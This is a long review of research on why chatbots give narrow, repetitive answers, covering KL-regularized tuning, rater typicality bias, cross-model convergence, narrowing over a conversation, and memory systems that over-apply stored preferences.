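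$$\max_{\pi}\;\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the tuned model gives answer $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the reference model's probability, and $r(y)$ is the reward. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models' probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. The number $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty.

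The best solution has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. To check this, solve the formula for $r(y)$ and put the result into the objective, which becomes $\beta\ln Z$ minus $\beta$ times the divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. The first term is fixed, and a divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

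The effect on variety is easiest to see by comparing two answers, $a$ and $b$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\;e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

If two answers earn the same reward, training with a penalty for departing from the reference model does not change the ratio of their probabilities. An answer that the reference model rarely gave stays rare compared with the common one, however good it is. If the rewards differ even slightly, a weak penalty (a small $\beta$) makes the better answer far more likely than the other. For example, if two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, the better one becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other with $\beta=0.1$, and about 22,000 times as likely with $\beta=0.01$.

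GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue from these ratios that the loss of variety comes from the training objective, not from a failure to optimise it. ("Mode collapse" is the usual technical name for concentration on the most common answer, the mode.) Under the common settings of a weak penalty and equal rewards for all correct answers, the ideal solution puts most of its probability on one kind of answer, so a better training algorithm would only reach that solution more reliably. They tested the argument by changing the objective to give good but rare answers a higher reward, and the tuned models became more varied without losing quality. This is direct evidence that the objective matters, but it doesn't show how much of the concentration in commercial chatbots comes from it.

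Other researchers blame different parts of the objective. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) attributes the problem to the particular divergence that developers use, which tends to favour a single peak, and recommends others. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the usual alternative can also produce a single peak. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximising average reward, which the penalty only counteracts. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that the penalty *prevents* collapse, because every answer that was possible before tuning keeps some probability. That is true of the formula, but almost no user will see an answer that has a 1 in 22,000 chance of appearing.

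### Do raters favour the familiar?

So far nothing in the objective favours common answers over equally good rare ones; it only preserves their lead. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that human ratings widen it. Psychologists have long found that people like things they have met before and judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. If raters share this *typicality bias*, the reward includes a bonus for familiar text. The researchers use the reference model's own probability as a measure of familiarity:

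$$r(y)=r_{\text{true}}(y)+\alpha\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality and $\alpha$ the strength of the bias. (They also allow for noise, which cancels out.) Putting this reward into the solution above gives

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

Among equally good answers, the last factor is the same for all, so tuning raises the old probabilities to a power greater than one and rescales them to sum to one. Suppose a model produces one of three equally good jokes about coffee, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If $\alpha$ is twice $\beta$, the power is 3. The cubes are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and dividing by their sum gives about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The effective number of jokes falls from 2.8 to 1.9, even though no rater thought the first joke was funnier than the others. A temperature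 of one-third involves the same arithmetic, but here it applies to whole answers and developers have built it into the model.

The researchers looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people had scored answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores and checked whether raters found the more typical answer more helpful. *Verbalized Sampling* estimates $\alpha$ at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which of two base models measured typicality. An answer whose typicality relative to its rival was one standard deviation above average was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rated the more helpful of the pair than an answer one standard deviation below average.

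This is good evidence that typical answers get better ratings, but weaker evidence that raters like them *because* they are typical. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, completeness or tone, and a base model may well assign higher probability to the better-written one. A second check has the same weakness. On four preference datasets, five base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability in 52 to 62 per cent of cases, but the researchers did not match these answers for correctness. The estimates of $\alpha$ also can't be used directly in the formula, because the regression used the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the total for the whole answer. The size of the effect in a real chatbot is therefore unknown. A direct test would be to remove the bias from a set of ratings, retrain the model and see whether its answers become more varied.

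### Comparing models before and after tuning

In early comparisons, researchers attributed most of this concentration to tuning on ratings. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), Robert Kirk and colleagues found in 2023 that this tuning reduced variety both among answers to one prompt and across prompts. Sonia Murthy, Tomer Ullman and Jennifer Hu later found less conceptual variety in tuned models on tasks such as associating words with colours. Another comparison, which Samanta and colleagues cite, found about 12 plausible continuations at each step in base models and 1.2 in tuned ones.

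In tests on newer models, more of the loss of variety occurred at the supervised stage. Fortier and colleagues gave the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind* to tuned versions of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, a model built on Llama. Average similarity was already above 0.7 for most requests after supervised fine-tuning, and later stages raised it only a little. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that the level of similarity means little, but the small later increase is informative. Parikh's census found a similar pattern without using embeddings. The share of answers that matched the chatbots' most common answer rose from 23 per cent in the base version of OLMo 3.1 to 54 after supervised fine-tuning, then to 58 after preference tuning and 57 after reinforcement learning. Some of the first increase comes from the model learning to answer at all.

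Karouzos and colleagues made the most detailed comparison, testing three versions of OLMo 3 with 7 billion parameters on 15 tasks. "Think" reasons at length before it answers, and "Instruct" answers directly. "RL-Zero" is trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without supervised fine-tuning or preference tuning. They collected 16 answers to each prompt, measured how much the answers differed in meaning, and compared the results with the base model's.

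| Version | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | 93% |

*Share of the base model's diversity that remains, averaged over 15 tasks, from the losses that Karouzos and colleagues report.*

The Think and Instruct models were trained with the same three methods and ended with about the same diversity, but they lost it at different points in training. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this difference to the training examples, since Think learned from answers by only two other models and Instruct learned from a broader mix. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the examples, because Instruct began as a copy of the fine-tuned Think model and then regained some diversity. The figures are also weak evidence about human taste, because the preference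 data for Instruct included pairs that a GPT model had judged.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always remove much variety. It removed little from RL-Zero, but RL-Zero's answers were also much worse. Its variants solved 50 to 61 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems at the first attempt, compared with 93 per cent for Think and 80 per cent for Instruct. A base model's variety includes its mistakes, so some of the narrowing caused by tuning does no harm. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, less than 10 per cent of the narrowing remained on one programming test, compared with 57 to 64 per cent on mathematics and 83 per cent on a test of following precise instructions.

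The narrowing can't be justified in the same way for stories. The effective number of distinct stories among the 16 fell from 6.9 in the base model to about 2.6 in Think and Instruct, even though an AI judge preferred the tuned models' stories in more than 97 per cent of comparisons. In Think, the vocabulary became more varied while the meanings converged, so a reader comparing two of its stories might notice the different wording and miss how similar their meanings are.

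Reasoning before answering seems to make models' answers more concentrated in some settings but not others. Parikh turned reasoning off in 25 chatbots that allow it, and 22 of them gave less conventional one-word answers, with average surprisal rising from 1.54 to 2.10 bits. When Karouzos and colleagues suppressed reasoning in Think, the lost variety did not return, although stories became slightly more varied. The two results are compatible because a model's answers can differ more from other models' answers without varying more among themselves.

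### Why models from different companies agree

A base model's preferences could explain why one chatbot repeats itself. They can explain why different chatbots give the same answers only if different base models have the same preferences, and the evidence for that is mixed. With the chatbot greeting, all three base models that Fortier and colleagues tested most often described doubt as a shadow and language as a bridge, but their most common metaphors for time, nostalgia and hope differed.

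Samanta and colleagues found that a distribution from OLMo 2's base model closely resembled the one Tülu 3 reached after fine-tuning, even though Tülu 3 has a different base model. They take this as a sign that the outcome depends on the task and on language data in general. However, they picked the closest match from 100 candidates after seeing Tülu 3's results, so some resemblance was likely anyway. Overlapping training text remains the natural explanation for the preferences that models share, but this is an inference, and testing it would require pretraining models on separate collections of text.

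Later training can also make models with a common origin answer differently. In Parikh's census, two versions of DeepSeek's V3 have average surprisals of 1.61 and 3.23 bits, although the company did not pretrain the second from scratch. The version with the higher surprisal differs mainly in spreading its answers more widely, and the gap narrows to 1.48 against 2.03 bits at a requested temperature of zero. Tuning can therefore change how much models agree, and if different companies' models still agree after it, their tuning is probably alike in some way too.

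One possible cause is *synthetic data*, which is model-written text used to train other models. In one documented case, OLMo 3 Think was trained on answers from Alibaba's QwQ and DeepSeek's R1, and the training data sources for OLMo 3 Instruct included three of OpenAI's GPT models. A chatbot from one organisation can thus pick up habits from three others. Jiang and colleagues suggest synthetic data and shared data pipelines as possible reasons for the similarity they measured, but say the causes are unclear because companies keep their training details private.

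The sandwich experiment suggests that a few copied answers are unlikely to spread an odd preference, but could easily strengthen one that the receiving model already has. Parikh tried to trace one case, the word "serendipity". The OLMo 3.1 base model never produced it in 199 attempts at picking a word, but after supervised fine-tuning it was the most common answer, at 14 per cent. It appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples, but among these it is the word that a simulated random-word tool returns most often. This is only a suggestive correlation, and later stages of training cut the word's share to 2 per cent.

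Companies may also reward the same things. If typicality bias is a general human trait, separate raters at different companies will still push their models in the same direction. AI judges could have a similar effect. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) analyses the scores that a Llama model gave to 38 other models. Among equally accurate models, those more similar to the judge scored higher, by about 0.06 for an increase of 0.1 in similarity. Developers who rely on the same judge would then be selecting for models that resemble it. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of a large set of answers. They found that reward models and AI judges matched people's ratings less well where individual tastes differed, even if the answers were of similar overall quality. A reward model that misses such differences gives developers little reason to preserve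 answers that only some people like. None of these studies trained chatbots with different raters or judges to see whether they became less alike.

Ratings can also lead models to share a style. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) warns that preference data often favour longer answers, particular formatting and agreement with the user, and that models learn these habits. Fortier and colleagues noticed more bold type in answers after the final stage of training. A shared style may explain some of the similarity between longer answers, but not the agreement in the one-word census, because one-word answers leave no room for style.

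## Does the range of options shrink as a conversation goes on?

A chatbot's suggestions tend to become less varied during a conversation, but the measured effect is small, and much of the narrowing is what the user asked for. Most of the evidence comes from written transcripts or simulated users. Few experiments measure how many options real people consider with a chatbot compared with a search engine. The closest ones suggest that people using a chatbot see fewer options and more often take the first.

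### How earlier turns shape later answers

Each time a user sends a message, the model normally receives the whole conversation so far, including its own replies, and predicts its next reply from all of it. If someone asks for a film and then adds that it must be a recent comedy, most films become unlikely answers. The model's own suggestions also affect later replies, because a text that has mentioned a film is more likely to mention it again, and because users often respond to the suggestions, for example by asking whether the second film is funny. Options already named therefore become more likely than similar ones the model left out. Unless the chatbot has a memory feature, this influence ends when the user opens a new conversation.

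Earlier turns can also widen the range of options, depending on what the user asks for next. When Kirsten and colleagues kept asking for a different person, they got far more names within one conversation than from separate conversations.

Less varied wording does not necessarily mean fewer options. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes long conversations between models in which the vocabulary shrank from turn to turn, but the replies remained varied in meaning and drifted away from the original topic. To measure whether options narrow, researchers therefore need to count the options rather than rely on vocabulary.

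### Film recommendations, turn by turn

In *Ask to Be Sure*, Bai, Liao and colleagues (2026) measured how the range of films a language model recommends changes during a conversation. They used INSPIRED, a public collection of conversations in which paid workers played both the person looking for a film and the person recommending one. After each of the user's messages, they gave the model the conversation so far and asked for the five films this user would most like to watch. They made each request five times and calculated the entropy from each film's share of the 25 recommendations. Across 300 conversations, average entropy fell by about 0.040 bits per turn.

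Entropy in bits uses logarithms to base 2, so the effective number is $2^H$. After $k$ turns, it has changed by a factor of

$$\frac{D_k}{D_0}=2^{-0.040\,k}$$

One turn reduces the effective number of films by less than 3 per cent, but ten turns would cut it by about a quarter, for example from 16 to 12. The true fall may be larger, because 25 recommendations can't have an effective number above 25. If the model started out choosing among a hundred films, the method would miss some of that variety.

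Individual exchanges also vary widely around the average. In one example that Bai and colleagues generated, two possible replies to the same request for a comedy reduced entropy by 1.73 and 0.73 bits, cutting the effective number of options by about 70 and 40 per cent.

Much of this narrowing is welcome, because the conversations were meant to find out what the user liked. Bai and colleagues treat a fall in entropy as a sign that the model has learned something useful, and they trained a small Llama model to favour replies that led to larger falls. In tests with simulated users, the share of conversations in which the model recommended the right film rose from 21.5 to 27.9 per cent. However, the reward does not depend on whether the model has settled on the right films, so a reply that makes it more certain of the wrong ones can score just as highly.

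The 300-conversation result also doesn't cover unwanted narrowing that a model might cause by reacting to its own earlier suggestions, because people wrote the recommender's side of each conversation.

### Follow-up questions about products

In *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which a model did write the recommendations. They work for Unusual, and their paper advises brands on marketing to AI. They audited about 37,000 runs in which models with web search answered questions such as which payroll software to buy, and checked the answers against a catalogue of 533 brands, sorted into five levels from category leaders to regional firms.

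Most runs had one question and one answer. The researchers also generated 750 four-turn conversations, 15 for each of 50 opening questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini gave the recommendations, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the buyer. The first replies mentioned the catalogue's brands about as often as the single answers did, but later replies mentioned fewer of them. The simulated buyer mostly asked about brands from the first reply, and the model seldom introduced others.

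Jack and colleagues conclude that continuing the conversation does not help brands that are missing at the start. Nearly all the lesser-known brands stayed absent, but a small effect is possible. In single answers, the average specialist brand appeared in 0.12 per cent of runs, which is low partly because most brands are irrelevant to any given question. Over four turns, this rose by 0.07 percentage points. The researchers regard the rise as noise, and it may be, but if real, it is an increase of more than half.

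Conversations that began with the same question grew less alike with each turn measured. The overlap between repeated runs, calculated as the number of websites the model retrieved in both divided by the number it retrieved in either, fell from 0.39 in the first turn to 0.19 in the second and 0.09 in the fourth. Two buyers could thus each stay with a few brands and still read about different ones, which would reduce breadth but preserve distinctiveness. This is only a hint, since the measure covers websites, not brands, and the test used just ten opening questions.

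The test involved only one pair of models and four turns, with no human buyers. The recommending model was small. In the single-answer runs, it named 7.7 brands per answer and recommended 3.3 of them, while GPT-5.5 named 16.4 and recommended 4.9, so GPT-5.5's users would have more to ask about after the first reply.

Real people's follow-up questions are more mixed. Citation Labs' *The Funnel's New Gatekeeper* (2026), a marketing firm's study of 48 people, includes 69 shopping tasks in which participants asked follow-up questions in AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search. They narrowed the request by price or specification in 42 per cent of these tasks, asked the AI to choose in 30 per cent, and moved to a different category or seller, which could bring in new options, in 26 per cent. *Enhancing Discoverability in Enterprise Conversational Systems with Proactive Question Suggestions* (2024)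 examined 250 interactions with a workplace assistant. Over 35 per cent of users' questions were unrelated to their earlier ones, and only 11 per cent followed up the assistant's reply. The workplace study did not cover shopping, but its results suggest that a simulated buyer who keeps asking about the first list is a poor guide to how everyone uses a chatbot.

### Separating wanted from unwanted narrowing

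Neither the film study nor the audit shows how much of the narrowing users wanted. A suitable test would hold the user's stated constraints fixed and vary the rest of the conversation. Suppose a woman has spent six turns choosing a film and has said that she wants a comedy under two hours long. Researchers could ask a model for a film many times in each of three conditions:

1. The model receives only her opening request.
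2. It receives her opening request and her stated constraints, in a new conversation.
3. It receives the whole conversation.

If $D_1$, $D_2$ and $D_3$ are the effective numbers of films in these conditions, then

$$\frac{D_3}{D_1}=\frac{D_2}{D_1}\times\frac{D_3}{D_2}$$

The first factor on the right measures the effect of her constraints, and the second measures the effect of everything else in the conversation. If the effective numbers were 20, 12 and 9, her constraints would have left 60 per cent of the original variety, and the rest of the conversation would have left 75 per cent of that. If the second factor were close to 1, the model would have narrowed its suggestions only as far as she asked.

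A fourth condition could keep her messages but remove the chatbot's replies, to test whether the model's own suggestions cause the extra narrowing. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) made a similar comparison on real conversations, but scored the answers' quality, not their variety. Shortened histories often worked about as well as full ones, and on multi-turn mathematics problems, removing the assistant's replies partly restored lost performance. The method in *ERGO* (2025), which restarts a conversation from the user's messages alone when the model seems confused, also improved performance. Both results suggest that a model's earlier replies can distort its later ones, but they don't show that those replies make it repeat the same options.

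For this test, researchers would have to rewrite messages such as "something like the second one", which make no sense without the chatbot's list. They would also have to decide whether a remark such as "I loved *Paddington*" is a constraint or just information. Since Parikh found that a small change of wording can greatly alter a model's answers, they should phrase the constraints in several ways. They should count only films that meet the constraints, because otherwise a model that stopped following them during a long conversation would seem to offer more variety.

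Some recommendation systems already keep stated constraints apart from everything else. *Entropy Guided Diversification and Preference Elicitation in Agentic Recommendation Systems* (Tran, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a car recommender that turns a user's requirements into database filters. It then finds an attribute that the user has not specified and that varies widely among the remaining cars, such as fuel type, and groups its suggestions by that attribute. A buyer who asked only for a cheap family car would see petrol, hybrid and electric models side by side. Tran and colleagues tested its recommendations with simulated users, so the results don't show whether real buyers would consider more cars.

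### How many options people see and consider

In the most direct experiment with real people, Allu and Kagan (*Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, 2026) asked 362 residents of New York and New Jersey to choose a live event from a catalogue of about 4,000. One in 20 had the chance to win a ticket to the event they chose, which gave them a reason to choose carefully. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use menus and a text search box, a chatbot that could suggest only events from the catalogue, or both.

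| | Menus and text search | Chatbot | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events displayed | 36.4 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| Subgenres displayed | 14.5 | 7.7 | 13.0 |
| Main categories searched, out of three | 1.87 | 1.10 | 1.62 |
| Participants who chose the first result | 12% | 23% | 14% |

*Averages per participant, from Allu and Kagan.*

People who used only the chatbot saw about a third fewer events and half as many subgenres. Allu and Kagan attribute this partly to the lack of a menu, which meant people could ask only for things they thought the catalogue contained. The order of the results probably contributed too. The menu version listed events by date, which mixes genres unless the user selects one, while the chatbot listed the closest matches first.

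This narrowing did not seem to help people find what they wanted. Chatbot users searched longer than menu users and were less satisfied with the event they chose, rating it 5.3 out of 7 compared with 5.9. Among those who began with no particular event in mind, chatbot users valued their choice about $16 less. The random assignment shows that the chatbot version caused these differences, but not that seeing fewer events caused the lower valuations.

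Allu and Kagan compared a chatbot with menus on a ticket site, not with web search. Citation Labs compared Google's AI Mode with its standard search, which may itself include AI summaries. In tasks about laptops and car insurance, 88 per cent of AI Mode shortlists came straight from the AI's answer, compared with 21 per cent in standard search. Three insurers made up about 64 per cent of final insurance choices in AI Mode and about 30 per cent in standard search. The differences are large, but they come from 56 AI Mode tasks and 36 search tasks, and the researchers told participants to shortlist only two or three options. The researchers don't report how many options people considered before choosing those.

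Visits to other websites are a rough guide to how many options people consider, because a person can consider several products without leaving a chatbot or visit five websites about one product. NIM's *How Generative AI Is Transforming Consumer Decision Making* describes an experiment in which 12 per cent of ChatGPT users visited outside websites, compared with 73 per cent of Google users.

A chatbot can also change which products people see without necessarily showing them fewer. Zac and Gal gave 265 people 15 euros each to buy clothing on Amazon. They found that chatbots shifted attention from best-selling products to established brands, and that people who used chatbots spent more without getting better-rated items.

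Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Search*, found that Americans visited more distinct websites, not fewer, after they began using chatbots. In more detailed data from 308 people, chatbot users visited about 6 websites in a browsing session that involved a chatbot but no search engine, 17 with a search engine alone and 21 with both. The low figure for chatbots alone is weak evidence of narrowing, because sessions with neither tool also averaged about 6. The figure for both tools may be high because people use both when a task is already complicated. People chose for themselves whether to use chatbots, so the overall increase may reflect users who were becoming more active online anyway.

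### What suggested follow-up questions do

Many chatbots suggest what to ask next, which could keep people on the same few options or lead them to new ones. Xie and Qi (2026), in *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, tested suggestions designed to widen the range. Both work at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company, and used posts from its platform. They showed 28 people feeds in which about 80 per cent of the posts came from two or three categories, such as food and fashion. Half then had an ordinary chat box. For the others, an AI assistant described what dominated the feed and offered clickable choices, including more travel posts or something completely new.

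Over 15 minutes, people with the clickable choices looked at 7.4 categories on average, compared with 4.1 for those with the chat box. The same participants had looked at 4.6 categories when they used a search bar. Half of those with the chat box did not open it in the first five minutes, and some said later that they hadn't known what to type.

The experiment was small, and the clickable choices were only part of the difference, because the assistant also pointed out how repetitive the feed was. It still shows that people will explore more widely when a system makes it easy. Suggestions that only compared the products in the chatbot's last reply might well have the opposite effect, but Xie and Qi did not test this.

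## Does a chatbot that remembers its user offer a narrower range over time?

A chatbot with *memory* stores facts from earlier conversations and uses them in later ones. It tends to give less varied answers than the same model without memory, at least when a question relates to a preference it has stored. Nearly all the evidence comes from models' answers, often to invented users. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) studied people in *Tailored to you*, but for only five days, and they did not measure how many options the chatbot offered or how widely people chose. Researchers have shown that memory can narrow what a chatbot offers at a given moment, but they have not shown that the range keeps shrinking over months.

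### How a remark becomes a memory

Chatting with a model does not change the model itself. Memory is separate software that saves text from one conversation and adds it to the prompt in another. It typically works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the conversation and writes down facts about the user, such as "loves the guitarist Pat Metheny".
2. The software stores these facts with their embeddings. In mem0, one such system, a model first compares each new fact with similar ones in the store. It then adds the fact, updates or deletes an old one, or does nothing.
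3. When the user asks a new question, the software looks for stored facts whose embeddings are close to the question's.
4. It inserts the closest matches into the prompt, and the model answers from the question and the facts together.

Commercial systems may work differently, but companies publish few details about them. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, note that OpenAI's help pages describe two kinds of memory in ChatGPT, saved facts and insights from past chats, but do not explain how it selects the insights. When the researchers tried to plant memories, they could not predict what ChatGPT would keep. It saved nothing from a set of political statements repeated up to ten times. It saved a memory after eight messages in a discussion of abortion, and then saved a one-line statement about diversity programmes at the first attempt.

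Each step can narrow later answers. Extraction can record a passing remark as a lasting trait, and storage can preserve a taste the user no longer has. Retrieval selects facts on a similar subject, which may be irrelevant to what the user wants. Once a fact is in the prompt, it makes related answers more likely, as earlier turns do within a conversation.

In one real conversation, a French-speaking user asked for help with a text about how much the musician Pat Metheny had meant to her. *MemBubble* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave five memory systems this conversation and many unrelated ones, then asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna to name a musician to represent a country at a diplomatic event. Without any history, the model named four different musicians in ten attempts, choosing the cellist Yo-Yo Ma seven times. With four of the memory systems it named Metheny all ten times, and with the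 fifth it did so nine times. Some answers chose him to represent France, although he is American.

Memory removed nearly all the variety from the answers this user received, but it probably made them more different from other people's, since most people who asked the same question without memory would hear about Yo-Yo Ma. Tan and colleagues measured only the loss of variety.

### How much variety memory removes

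Tan and colleagues built 1,000 cases like this one from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection of real conversations. Language models picked out a lasting preference from each conversation and identified its category. For example, if someone preferred Python for a certain kind of cloud program, the category was programming languages. Another model, which did not see the preference, wrote a question asking for one member of that category in a different situation. The researchers placed the original conversation at a random point in a history averaging about 38 conversations. They asked six models each question ten times, with each memory system, with no history, and with the whole history in the prompt.

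Two answers counted as the same if a user who had read one would gain little from the other. A language model sorted each set of ten, and its groupings agreed fairly well with those of two human annotators. In the Metheny case, answers that named the same musician counted as one, whatever country they mentioned. The researchers calculated the entropy of each set. The ten answers without history have an entropy of 1.36 bits, or an effective number of 2.6. Ten answers that all name Metheny have an entropy of zero and an effective number of 1.

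| What the model received with the question | Change in entropy compared with no history |
|---|---|
| The whole history | +2% |
| MemoryOS: passages from short-, medium- and long-term stores | −22% |
| NaiveRAG: the most similar past conversations, unaltered | −23% |
| MemoryBank: past exchanges and summaries of events | −40% |
| A-Mem: linked notes | −40% |
| mem0: short facts | −47% |

*Averages over six models, from Tan and colleagues.*

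Across the five memory systems, entropy was 34.1 per cent lower than with no history and 34.7 per cent lower than with the whole history. The whole history made little difference on average, although it cut entropy by about a quarter for Claude Haiku 4.5 and raised it by about a fifth for GLM-5.3 Flash. With memory, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same answer all ten times to about 34 per cent of the questions, compared with 6 per cent with no history.

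The whole history included the same remarks about Metheny, so access to a user's tastes does not by itself narrow the answers. The narrowing seems to happen because a memory system picks out a taste and places it next to the question. NaiveRAG keeps the original wording and still cut entropy by 23 per cent, so retrieval alone has a substantial effect. The cut was twice as large with mem0, which extracts short facts from conversations. But the systems also retrieved different numbers of items, so extraction may not be the reason for the larger cut.

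These figures are not estimates for everyday use, because Tan and colleagues kept only questions that drew varied answers without memory and for which the remembered preference was a natural answer. Many real requests have nothing to do with any remembered preference. The researchers also filled out the histories with conversations drawn at random from the two collections, so each history implied a mix of interests that no single person had.

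The test with longer histories comes closest to showing what happens over time. On 200 of the cases, the researchers varied the number of unrelated conversations in the history from none to 100. A-Mem reduced the number of distinct answers among ten by 1.39 with no unrelated conversations and by 0.54 with 100. For mem0, the reduction shrank less, from 1.24 to 0.93. A long-standing user with many interests might therefore see less narrowing from any one of them. Someone who returns to jazz every week might see more, but the researchers did not test repeated preferences, and their histories did not change in response to the answers.

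They also tried several simple adjustments:

- An instruction to give each user a novel answer had little effect.
- Rewording the question in ten ways produced more varied answers in every condition, but answers with memory remained less varied than answers without it.
- Raising the temperature above 1 added little.
- More reasoning before the answer tended to reduce variety slightly.
- Retrieving 20 memories instead of one narrowed the gap a little for most systems, but not for mem0.

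### Which memories should count

Less variety is not always a fault, since a jazz lover might be pleased to hear Metheny's name again. To judge when it is a fault, researchers have to decide which memories should affect an answer. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) sorts pairs of preferences and requests into three types. The right label is *ignore* if the preference has no bearing on the request, as when someone who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for audio to help them sleep. It is *support* if the user would want suggestions based on the preference alongside general ones, and *dominate* if the user would want only suggestions based on it.

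Feng and colleagues call it a "filter bubble" error when a user's preference dominates an answer in which it should have had a supporting role or none. This use of the term is narrower than usual because it describes a single answer rather than a gradual process.

On a test set of 953 human-checked examples, people correctly ignored irrelevant preferences 86 per cent of the time. Four models did so between 6 and 38 per cent of the time, even though their prompt included an instruction to judge whether each preference applied. When the models wrote full answers, they rarely left out a relevant preference, so most of their mistakes were using irrelevant ones. A language model wrote the preferences to fit the three labels, and some may have been unusually easy to apply by mistake.

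Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences, but their figures don't clearly support this. GPT-5 scored 12 per cent and GPT-4.1 28 per cent, but the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, scored only 6 per cent. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite among open models, where larger ones were less likely to bring in irrelevant personal details.

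Feng and colleagues got better results by having the model consider how the user would have phrased each possible request. Someone who wanted rhythmic music at bedtime would probably have mentioned it, so a plain request for sleep audio suggests that the preference doesn't apply. They report that this method resolved nearly 80 per cent of a set of failures from a commercial assistant.

A chatbot can keep reinforcing a preference after the user has had enough of it, even if the preference is relevant. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) includes a test for this "personalization fatigue". In one version, the chatbot receives a series of varied questions that all invite it to bring up the same preference.

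### Useful options that disappear

Wang and colleagues looked for options useful to the user that personalised answers left out. They combined 50 invented users with 100 requests for advice and pooled the models' answers to each request, which gave about 20 options per request. A language model then marked the options that would be useful to each user, and human checkers agreed with about 84 per cent of its judgements. An answer's score is the share of these options it includes. Options that the user's circumstances rule out don't count, so the score doesn't penalise answers for this welcome kind of narrowing.

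Across 13 models, answers included an average of 81 per cent of the useful options when the models had no personal information about the user. This fell to 55 per cent when the models could retrieve memories of past conversations, 43 per cent when they received a profile of the user, and 40 per cent with both. The options left out depended partly on the user's gender, age and physical health. Wang and colleagues conclude that personalisation amplifies stereotypes.

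The size of the effect is uncertain. In a separate analysis of 800 answers, the same researchers estimate that a profile lowers the score by 0.055 and memory by 0.025. If those figures are on a scale from 0 to 1, they are far smaller than the falls in the main results. The score also favours long lists, so an answer that explains four options in detail can score lower than one that names eight, though some users may prefer the detailed answer.

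Asking models to consider first whether they needed the personal information largely stopped them from mentioning irrelevant details, but it did much less to restore missing options. GPT-5.4 mini's score rose from 39 to 45 per cent, compared with 87 per cent when it had no personal information. A profile can evidently still limit an answer when the model doesn't mention it.

### Preferences that go out of date

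A chatbot can also keep following a stored preference after the user's tastes have changed. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) contains six months of generated conversation for each of 360 simulated users. In one case, a woman who likes Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and starts to want direct advice, but never says so. The model has to choose the reply that suits her best from five options, one of which fits her old preference.

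If a model's mistakes were evenly spread, a quarter would be the outdated option, but all 25 models chose it more often. The best model answered 52.8 per cent of all the questions correctly. This understates ordinary performance, because the researchers had removed questions that any of five models could answer without the full history. With the memory system mem0, models did about as well as with the full history. It did not help because the conversation about the new job does not include the new preference. When the researchers added one sentence stating the change, the accuracy of two of the newest models rose by 11 to 22 percentage points.

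Li and colleagues also measured how often real people's preferences change. Over 13 weeks, 160 people rated preferences that a planned event might affect, before the event and about two weeks later. After 17.5 per cent of the events, at least two of the six ratings had moved by three points or more on a seven-point scale. Most events therefore left most preferences roughly unchanged, so a chatbot that relies on remembered preferences will often be right in the short term. The study does not show how many preferences last for years.

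### Politics and agreement

Memory can also affect which problems and solutions a chatbot mentions. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu set up accounts for two invented users with views typical of Republican and Democratic voters on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination. Without naming a party, they gave these views to ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, through either memory or custom instructions, a box where users describe themselves. A third user gave no views. The researchers then asked eight questions on other subjects.

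When asked for three ways to improve America, ChatGPT suggested border security and local school choice to the Republican user with custom instructions, and public school funding, electoral reform and clean energy to the Democratic user. It also included border security in the Republican user's list of ways to improve the world. Its choice of news stories and scientific developments showed no political pattern, and its answers about the effects of climate change were broadly similar.

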